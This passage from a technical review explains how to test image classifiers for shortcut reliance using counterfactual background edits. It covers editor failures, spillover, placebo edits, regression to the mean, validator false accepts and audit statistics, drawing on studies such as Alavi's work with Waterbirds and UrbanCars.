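But this only works if someone keeps the solver's full state. An ordinary image file contains only one copy, with rounded values. In the one-pixel example, someone who had only the value 1.1 and used it for both copies would get back 1.001 instead of 1. With real pictures, compression loses more information, and reversing an edit also requires the captions and settings used to make it. Storing the original picture would be easier than storing all of this.

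### Reversible editors that disagree

Even a perfectly reversible editor can produce the wrong counterfactual. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) explains that a counterfactual is identifiable only if every causal model that fits the observed data gives the same answer. A counterfactual for a single number is identifiable if the process that generates it is invertible and never reverses the order of its inputs, and if the unrecorded details are independent of the recorded features. Invertibility is not enough for pictures, which consist of many numbers, because a model can rotate the unrecorded details among themselves without changing the overall distribution of pictures.

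Suppose, for example, that pictures of birds differ only in the background, the length of the bill and the brightness of the light, that bill length and brightness follow the same bell curve on suitable scales, and that all three are independent. One editor replaces the lake with a forest and keeps the other two values. A second editor makes the same replacement but also swaps the values of bill length and brightness, so that a long-billed bird in average light becomes a bird with an average bill in bright light. Both editors produce exactly the right mixture of forest pictures. Both have perfect composition and reversibility, and both always produce a forest background. But the second editor has changed bill length, which helps to determine the bird's species, and none of the three measurements can detect the change unless somebody has recorded bill length as a feature.

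De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested the problem on ellipses, where they could calculate the right answer. An editor received one point on an ellipse and its angle, and had to infer the points at other angles. An invertible model used for this task in an earlier study had an average error of 607% when the angle was independent of the ellipse's shape, but 1% in a different version where the model could use an additional variable related to both.

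The paper's own method requires the model to move points as little as possible overall, which extends the idea of preserving order to many dimensions. Its error in the independent case was 0.76%, compared with 2.3% for a similar model without this requirement. The guarantee depends on further conditions, including smooth distributions, and the calculation is still difficult for large images.

They also applied the method to chest X-rays. When an older editor changed the disease, the ranking score of a classifier for the patient's race moved by 16 points, compared with 0.6 points for their method. Their method is much better at leaving other features alone, but De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that good scores on the three measurements are not evidence that a counterfactual is causally valid.

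A shortcut test can tolerate some of this uncertainty. When an edit replaces a lake with a forest, many different forests would work equally well, as long as the bird stays the same. A validator that checks the bill, feet and plumage is therefore more useful to a tester than a proof that the background is unique.

### Restoring the pixels and restoring the output

Most of these studies report reversibility as a distance between images. A tester is more interested in the tested model's output, and the two can differ. With $\tilde x$ for the picture after the edit and its reversal, the two errors are

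$$d(x,\tilde x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad |f(x)-f(\tilde x)| .$$

Suppose a model gives a 0.90 probability that a bird by a lake is a waterbird. Replacing the lake with a forest lowers the output to 0.55, and replacing the forest with a new lake raises it to 0.89. The output is then within 0.01 of its original value, even though the new lake may differ from the old one at almost every pixel. The model seems to respond to lakes in general rather than to that particular lake. Conversely, a faint signal or a slightly altered bill barely affects the average pixel error but may change the output considerably.

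A restored output is still weak evidence that the forward edit was valid, because two mistakes can cancel. An editor trained on pictures in which waterbirds usually appear by water might shorten the bill when it adds a forest, then lengthen it again when it restores the lake. The model's outputs for the original, edited and restored images might be 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90. If changing only the background would have given 0.55, the true effect of the background is 0.35, but the test measures 0.60. The round trip doesn't reveal this error, because both the bill and the output return to their original values.

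An output that does not return to its original value is also ambiguous. If it comes back as 0.70, the new lake may show less water than the old one, or the edits may have permanently damaged the bird. Generating several lakes from the same forest picture helps separate these explanations. Outputs scattered around 0.90 would suggest that the first new lake was unusual. If they all stay near 0.70, the cause could be damage, a trace of the editing process, or an editor whose lakes all differ from real ones. A placebo edit that replaces the original lake directly with another lake measures the same disturbance without going through a forest.

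## Testing with large edits: failures and controls

A tester has to repaint most of the picture to find out whether a bird classifier uses the background. The new scene may not be the one requested, the bird may change too, and the classifier may react to the repainting itself. Testers have a control for each problem, but no single control covers all three.

### How often a repainted background is the right one

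Alavi measured how editors fail on Waterbirds, Waterbirds-2S and UrbanCars. These datasets contain composited images with masks of the bird or car, and Alavi trained detectors to recognise the background type, so a program could check every edit.

A pilot study compared three editors on 200 images from each set, using hand-written requests such as moving a bird from land to water. The first, InstructPix2Pix, redraws the whole image. The second is a variant that then pastes the original bird or car back over the result. The third, Stable Diffusion 1.5 used for inpainting, fills in only the area outside an automatically drawn mask of the object. A vision-language model acted as the validator and accepted an edit if the object seemed unchanged and the request fulfilled.

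InstructPix2Pix altered the object in 75 to 81% of its edits, and the validator missed many of these changes. Of the edits it accepted, 39% on Waterbirds-2S, 64% on Waterbirds and 81% on UrbanCars had an altered object. Pasting the object back or inpainting around it reduced that share to zero. Alavi counted an edit as usable if the validator accepted it, the detectors found the requested feature and the object was intact. On average, 4.8% of plain InstructPix2Pix edits were usable, compared with 28.3% of edits with the object pasted back and 38.8% of inpainted edits.

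Inpainting produced the requested background in 48 to 79% of cases, depending on the image set, but it put the requested second object into UrbanCars pictures in only 18 to 27% of cases. No editor succeeded in adding or removing a watermark in more than 9% of cases.

The main experiment was harder because language models wrote the requests after comparing images that were easy for the tested model with images that were difficult for it. Only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true type of background, partly because some requests, such as adding a sailboat, did not require a different type. The object was damaged in only one of 6,922 accepted test edits, and in at most 0.3% of the edited images that Alavi later used for training.

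With the object protected, the main problem is therefore edits that fail to make the requested change. The validator did not catch these failures reliably. In the Waterbirds pilot, it judged 92.5% of the inpainted edits to have been carried out, but the detectors found the requested background in only 53% of the edits it accepted. Failed edits make a shortcut look weaker than it is and make retraining less effective as a repair. Retraining on generated edits raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 80.0%, whereas the same procedure with exact edits reached 93.5%.

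The edits had another problem on UrbanCars. The second object, such as a cow or a road sign, stands in the background, so every edit that removed a feature repainted both the object and its surroundings. The type of object changed in about 70% of the edits. If the tested model's output falls after such an edit, the cause could be the loss of either the countryside or the cow.

Before retraining on these images, reversing only the background lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, and reversing only the object lowered it by 10.1. After retraining, in the run for which Alavi gives these figures, the drops were 12.1 and 2.8 points. The network had mainly learned to ignore the object, which the edits had replaced incidentally.

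Both editors date from 2022, and newer ones follow instructions better but are still imperfect at changing backgrounds. FLUX-Kontext scored 6.93 out of 10 on this task in experiments by Tewel and colleagues. That score combines success with preservation, so we can't convert it into a success rate. Anyone planning a test can repeat Alavi's pilot with their own editor, since a few hundred composited images with known backgrounds are enough to measure how often the editor succeeds.

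### Changes outside the requested region

Recent editors also change things they weren't asked to change. *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (Li and Chu, 2026) measured this for five editors on 200 pictures containing Chinese text, including shop fronts, receipts and app screenshots. Each request was to replace the text inside a marked box. Li and Chu slightly blurred the original and edited pictures to suppress compression noise, and compared them in greyscale. Their spillover rate is the share of pixels outside the box whose brightness differed by more than 15 levels out of 255.

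| Editor | Spillover rate | Separate changed regions per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2511 | 3.49% | 40 |
| WanX 2.6 | 6.92% | 105 |
| FireRed | 7.55% | 80 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 11.12% | 241 |
| Nano Banana | 11.46% | 89 |

In a million-pixel picture with a box covering a tenth of it, these rates correspond to about 31,000 to 103,000 changed pixels outside the box. The method also misses fine detail that the blur removes and colour changes that leave the brightness the same, and a classifier might respond to either.

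Some of the unintended changes were related to the request. When Li and Chu asked the editor to change the sign "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore", it also changed "Old Wang Special Noodles" on a distant menu to "Xinhua Special Noodles". Such errors are particularly harmful in a shortcut test because they alter features that tend to occur with the requested one, like the enlarged hearts that RoentMod added to X-rays.

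Li and Chu go further, interpreting such changes as evidence that editors understand relations in the world. They point out that 40 to 58% of changed regions resemble the edited text at every distance from the box. But they set the threshold for "resembling" near the median similarity, so about half of all regions would pass it anyway. The steady share shows only that resemblance does not fall with distance. The noodle menu is a clear case of related spillover, but the percentages don't show how common such cases are.

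These figures come from small text edits, not background swaps, and the two tasks require different parts of the image to stay unchanged. A text edit should change only a small box, while a background swap can change almost everything except the bird, where stray changes would damage the core feature.

### Replacing a lake with another lake

A placebo edit repeats the operation without changing the suspected feature. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a duck on a lake a logit margin of 4.0 in favour of "waterbird". The tester first repaints the background as a different lake, and the margin falls to 3.4. Then the tester repaints the original background as a forest, and the margin falls to 1.0. The placebo effect is 3.4 − 4.0 = −0.6 and the effect of the forest edit is 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0. Subtracting the placebo effect leaves

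$$-3.0-(-0.6)=-2.4 ,$$

which is the estimated effect of having a forest instead of a lake.

With $f$ for the margin, $x$ for the original, $x_L$ for the new lake and $x_F$ for the forest, the calculation is

$$\big[f(x_F)-f(x)\big]-\big[f(x_L)-f(x)\big]=f(x_F)-f(x_L).$$

The original cancels out, so the comparison is between two edited pictures. Both went through the same editor, and any seam, blur or trace of redrawing that affects them equally also cancels. This works only with signed changes, because the original no longer cancels if the tester takes absolute values before subtracting.

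The subtraction cannot remove an error that occurs only in the forest edit. If the editor shortens the duck's bill when it draws a forest but not when it draws a lake, the −2.4 includes the effect of the shorter bill. The duck may also stand out more against dark trees than against water.

A small change to the whole picture is a poor substitute for a placebo. In a test with exact edits, Alavi originally compared the effect of each suspected feature with that of a slight change in brightness and a slight blur. To check this procedure, Alavi ran it on 30 placebos, which replaced a background with another of the same type, moved a watermark, or replaced a second object with another of the same kind. The procedure wrongly identified ten of the 30 as real shortcuts.

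Alavi then added a placebo to the controls and reran the tests with a second, independently drawn placebo as the suspected feature. With only brightness and blur as controls, 14 of 64 such tests falsely detected a shortcut. With the placebo control added, none did, and all 34 tests of real features were still positive. Alavi chose the placebo control after seeing the earlier results, so the comparison is a check on the method rather than a planned experiment.

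The real effects were large enough to remain after subtracting the placebo effect. On Waterbirds, switching the background from the usual type to the other lowered the margin by about 8.8 on average, and the placebo lowered it by about 1.9. The placebo mattered most after Alavi had retrained the networks to ignore a feature. Brightness and blur still gave a positive result in 9 of 28 repeat tests, where the margin moved by only 0.5 to 1.6, and the placebo control rejected all nine.

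Those placebos were exact, but a generated placebo can change the feature it is supposed to preserve. For the generated edits, Alavi made placebos by having the inpainting editor redraw the same region from a description of what was already there. The table shows how often the type of background changed in accepted edits and in their placebos.

| Image set | Edits removing a feature | Their placebos | Edits adding a feature | Their placebos |
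|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | 14.5% | 1.6% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Waterbirds | 17.0% | 6.0% | 25.4% | 15.2% |
| UrbanCars | 42.6% | 21.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% |

Suppose the background changes type in a share $p$ of the real edits and a share $q$ of the placebos, and each such change moves the output by $\tau$. If everything else about the edits has the same average effect, the difference between the two averages is

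$$(p-q)\,\tau .$$

For removals on UrbanCars, $p-q$ is 0.426 − 0.213 = 0.213, so the test would measure about a fifth of the true effect. For additions on Waterbirds-2S, $p-q$ is slightly negative, so the estimate could have the wrong sign. A tester should therefore check placebos as carefully as real edits. Dropping failures of both kinds helps, but the result then applies only to pictures the editor handles well.

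### Why images with extreme scores move

Alavi's placebos had such large effects partly because of how the test selected its images. The test removed suspected features from the 100 images in each class with the highest margins, and added them to the 100 with the lowest. This selection was sensible because the features were likely to be present in the first group and absent from the second, but almost any large edit will lower the highest margins and raise the lowest.

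Regression to the mean can change the margin even when an edit keeps the same type of background. An image ends up among the highest scorers partly by luck. Its lake may raise the classifier's margin more than most lakes would, for instance because of the colour of the water, so the margin will usually fall when the editor replaces it with another lake. Among the lowest scorers, the original background was unusually unhelpful, so replacing it tends to raise the margin.

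A simple model gives the size of the shift. Split the margin into a part $K$ that the edit leaves alone and a part $B$ that depends on the particular lake:

$$M=K+B .$$

Suppose the two parts are independent and follow bell curves with variances $v_K$ and $v_B$, that $B$ averages zero, and that the average margin is $\mu$. For an image whose margin is $m$, replacing the lake with a random one changes the margin on average by

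$$-\frac{v_B}{v_K+v_B}\,(m-\mu).$$

If the choice of lake accounts for 30% of the variance in the margin and the average margin is 5, the margin will fall by 1.5 for images selected for a margin of 10 and rise by 1.5 for those selected for a margin of 0.

Regression to the mean looks just like a shortcut in Alavi's test because both shifts go in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Removing a helpful feature should lower a high margin, and adding one should raise a low margin. A slight change in brightness does not expose the problem because it keeps the same lake, which leaves $B$ almost unchanged. A placebo draws a new lake, so its effect includes the same shift as the real edit. Testers can also avoid the shift by choosing images at random, but they still need a placebo to account for traces of editing.

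### Sham edits and the extent of the background

Wang and Lu used a similar control, which they call a sham edit, when they replaced a network's internal values at the background's location, one layer at a time. They counted a cue as locked in once, for at least three layers in a row, the replacement reproduced at most 20% of the effect of editing the picture. They also measured how much of the internal difference between the two images remained at the background's original location. In 80 to 89% of the pairs for which they could identify the layer at which each change happened, the difference spread to other locations before the replacement stopped working.

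Editing a background out of a picture works by definition here, since the measure uses the effect of that edit as its standard. A replacement stops working when it is made deep in the network and only at the background's original location. The paper's subtitle, which states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", is broader than this finding and might wrongly suggest that editing the picture is futile.

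For the sham edit, Wang and Lu replaced the background with another of the same type and took the internal values from that image. This did not produce the characteristic pattern of strong control in early layers and a lasting loss of control in later ones. Replacing values at random locations did not produce the pattern either, while replacing them at locations next to the cue gave an intermediate result. Wang and Lu present this comparison as representative curves without a table of values, so it supports their interpretation but does not show how large the sham effect was.

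They also varied how much of the image counted as background. A cell in a late layer combines information from a wide area, so a mask that follows the bird's outline exactly may miss cells that carry background information. Widening the mask by one, two or four cells moved the loss of control to later layers, but the loss remained common. The exact depth at which control is lost therefore depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary.

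Finally, they compared two ways of choosing the new background: always from the opposite type, or at random from all the available backgrounds. Over 2,312 pairs, the depths at which control was lost had a rank correlation of 0.79, so an early loss under one method usually meant an early loss under the other. Agreement was looser for individual images. The two depths were within a tenth of the network's length for 60% of the pairs and within a fifth for 86%, so the result for one image can depend noticeably on which background replaced the old one.

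### When the validator accepts a bad edit

Automated tests rely on a validator to discard edits that damage the core feature. A damaging edit that the validator misses is called a false accept. For example, an editor might turn a blonde woman into a man and also darken the hair. A blond-hair classifier that ignores sex would correctly lower its output, but if the validator passes the picture, the tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses sex as a shortcut.

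Something close to this happened in Alavi's experiment with photographs of faces. One hypothesis was that the classifier responded to whether the picture showed a man, and the edits passed the statistical test. In an audit of the 33 accepted edits, 11 were judged to have also changed the hair colour or the person's identity, and Alavi discarded the hypothesis.

The suspicion was still reasonable, because sex is the known shortcut in this dataset and the classifier was right about only 45% of blond men. The audit showed only that these edits could not test the hypothesis. A tester in this position needs a better editor or another kind of evidence, such as a subgroup comparison.

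An audit takes a random sample of accepted edits and has a reliable reviewer check each one. Even a sample without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $\delta$, the chance that 50 randomly chosen edits are all good is $(1-\delta)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\delta=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058 .$$

If all 50 edits are good, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5.8%. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to samples that contain errors. Alavi rejects a type of edit if the upper bound on its error rate exceeds 15%, so three errors in 50 would pass but four would not. For the 11 errors in 33, the bound is about 49%.

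The next step is to correct the measured result. Let $\Gamma$ be the flip rate on good edits, $\Gamma_{\text{bad}}$ the flip rate on false accepts and $\Gamma_{\text{acc}}$ the flip rate on all accepted edits, which is the only one the tester observes directly. Then

$$\Gamma_{\text{acc}}=(1-\delta)\,\Gamma+\delta\,\Gamma_{\text{bad}} .$$

Since $\Gamma_{\text{bad}}$ cannot be negative,

$$\Gamma\le\frac{\Gamma_{\text{acc}}}{1-\delta} .$$

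This is Alavi's correction, with the audit's upper bound in place of $\delta$. It limits how much the model could depend on the feature, which is useful for showing that a repaired model is safe. Someone trying to prove that a shortcut exists needs the opposite limit. The same equation provides it, because $\Gamma_{\text{bad}}$ cannot exceed 1:

$$\Gamma\ge\frac{\Gamma_{\text{acc}}-\delta}{1-\delta} .$$

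Suppose 40% of the accepted edits flip the label and a third of the accepted edits are false accepts. The flip rate on good edits could then be anything from 10% to 60%. If false accepts made up 49%, the audit's upper bound, the lowest possible flip rate would be zero, so the edits would not show that the model uses a shortcut. With an error rate of 5.8%, the range would be 36% to 42%.

The correction assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Alavi had no human reviewers for the generated edits and used two other models instead. In the pilot, these models flagged 43 to 56% of the InstructPix2Pix edits that had redrawn the object. Redrawing does not always change what the object is, so the share of real errors they missed is unknown. The calculation also assumes that the validator does not favour certain pictures. If it accepts mainly edits of large, clear birds, which the tested model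 can recognise without the background, the test will underestimate the shortcut however many edits the reviewer checks.

A validator may rely on the same shortcut as the model being tested. CLIP, used as a bird classifier without further training, correctly classified only 73.6% of the Waterbirds-2S images in its worst group. In another experiment, Alavi trained an editor to change the tested model's output while producing images that CLIP would still accept. On the cat and dog pictures, the editor learned to cover 70 to 99% of the image with a pattern, and CLIP accepted about three quarters of the results. In the same kind of experiment on Waterbirds-2S, CLIP accepted 92% of the damaging edits. An editor trained against a validator will learn to make bad edits that the validator accepts, so the audit needs a reviewer that wasn't used in the training.

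False accepts can also harm training. Alavi trained a network on Waterbirds-2S images with random backgrounds. Replacing the bird in 5% of them with one of the other class, while keeping the old label, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In those images the bird no longer matched the label but the watermark usually did, so the network learned to rely more on the watermark. When Alavi randomised the watermark as well, the network tolerated more errors.

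### Several random backgrounds for each image

A single forest may be unusually dark or contain a pond. To reduce the influence of such details, a tester can paste the same bird onto several forests and several lakes. Suppose the margins with four forests are 1.4, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.3, and those with four lakes are 3.9, 3.1, 3.6 and 3.0. The averages are 1.0 and 3.4, so the estimated effect is −2.4. A tester who used only one forest and one lake could have gotten an estimate anywhere from −1.6 to −3.7.

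With $b$ for the bird and $s$ for a scene, the average estimates

$$\tau(b)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{forest}}\,[f(b,s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{lake}}\,[f(b,s)] .$$

An exact counterfactual would be a single difference, $f(b,s^*)-f(b,s)$, where $s$ is the lake in the photograph and $s^*$ is the forest that would have been there instead. The photograph contains almost no information about $s^*$, and sampling more forests does not add any. More samples make the average more precise but do not reduce the variation among forests. If half of all forests raise the margin by 2 and the other half lower it by 2, the average effect is close to zero, although the true effect for this photograph could be either $+2$ or $-2$.

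A shortcut test usually needs the average over scenes, because the hypothesis is about forests and lakes in general. But that average depends on which scenes are included. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are bamboo and broadleaf forests, and a snowy pine forest might have a different effect. Testers should therefore report which scenes they used and how much the results varied between them.

For the average over a whole test set, it is more efficient to use more images than more backgrounds per image. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of the true effect between images and $\sigma_B^2$ the variance that comes from the choice of one forest and one lake. With $n$ images and $k$ pairs of backgrounds for each, the variance of the overall average is

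$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{nk} .$$

Suppose $\sigma_T$ is 1, $\sigma_B$ is 2, and the tester can run at most 1,000 pairs. The standard error is 0.07 with 1,000 images and one pair each, and 0.12 with 100 images and ten pairs each. Several backgrounds per image are still useful when the tester wants to know how the model treats a particular image, or whether its response varies from one forest to another.

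### What each remedy controls

The remedies deal with different sources of error, so one cannot replace another.

| Remedy | What it controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mask around the area to be edited | Changes to the bird and anything else outside that area | The edit fails, or another suspected feature inside the area changes too |
| Pasting the object back | Damage to the object by an editor that redraws the whole picture | A seam or a remnant of the redrawn object appears around the outline |
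| Several random backgrounds | The peculiarities of one scene | Every edit shares the same flaw |
| Placebo edit | Traces of editing and the shift in images with extreme scores | The real edit causes damage that the placebo does not |
| Audit of accepted edits | The validator's error rate | The reviewer overlooks errors, or checks the object but not the background |

A mask would have prevented the confusion in UrbanCars if it had protected the second object as well as the car. The tester could then have edited the background and the object separately, then together. Placebos only partly solve this problem. In Alavi's generated edits, the type of second object changed in 69 to 73% of the real edits and about 68% of the placebos, so subtracting the placebo results would remove most of the object's contribution if that contribution was similar in both groups.

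Wang and Lu combined several of these controls for Spawrious, whose computer-generated pictures of dogs come without masks. They required two segmentation models to agree closely on the dog's outline. For the new background, they used an inpainting model to remove the dog from another picture in the benchmark. They generated three versions of each empty scene, kept the one with the lowest score from an animal detector, and rejected it if that score was 0.20 or higher. They then copied the original dog's pixels onto the scene and softened the edge.

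They also inspected 100 pairs for each combination of image set and replacement method, looking for damaged objects, visible seams and unchanged backgrounds. If more than five pairs failed, they revised the settings and inspected a new sample. A sample with five failures passes, but the true failure rate could still be about 10%, so the correction for false accepts remains useful.
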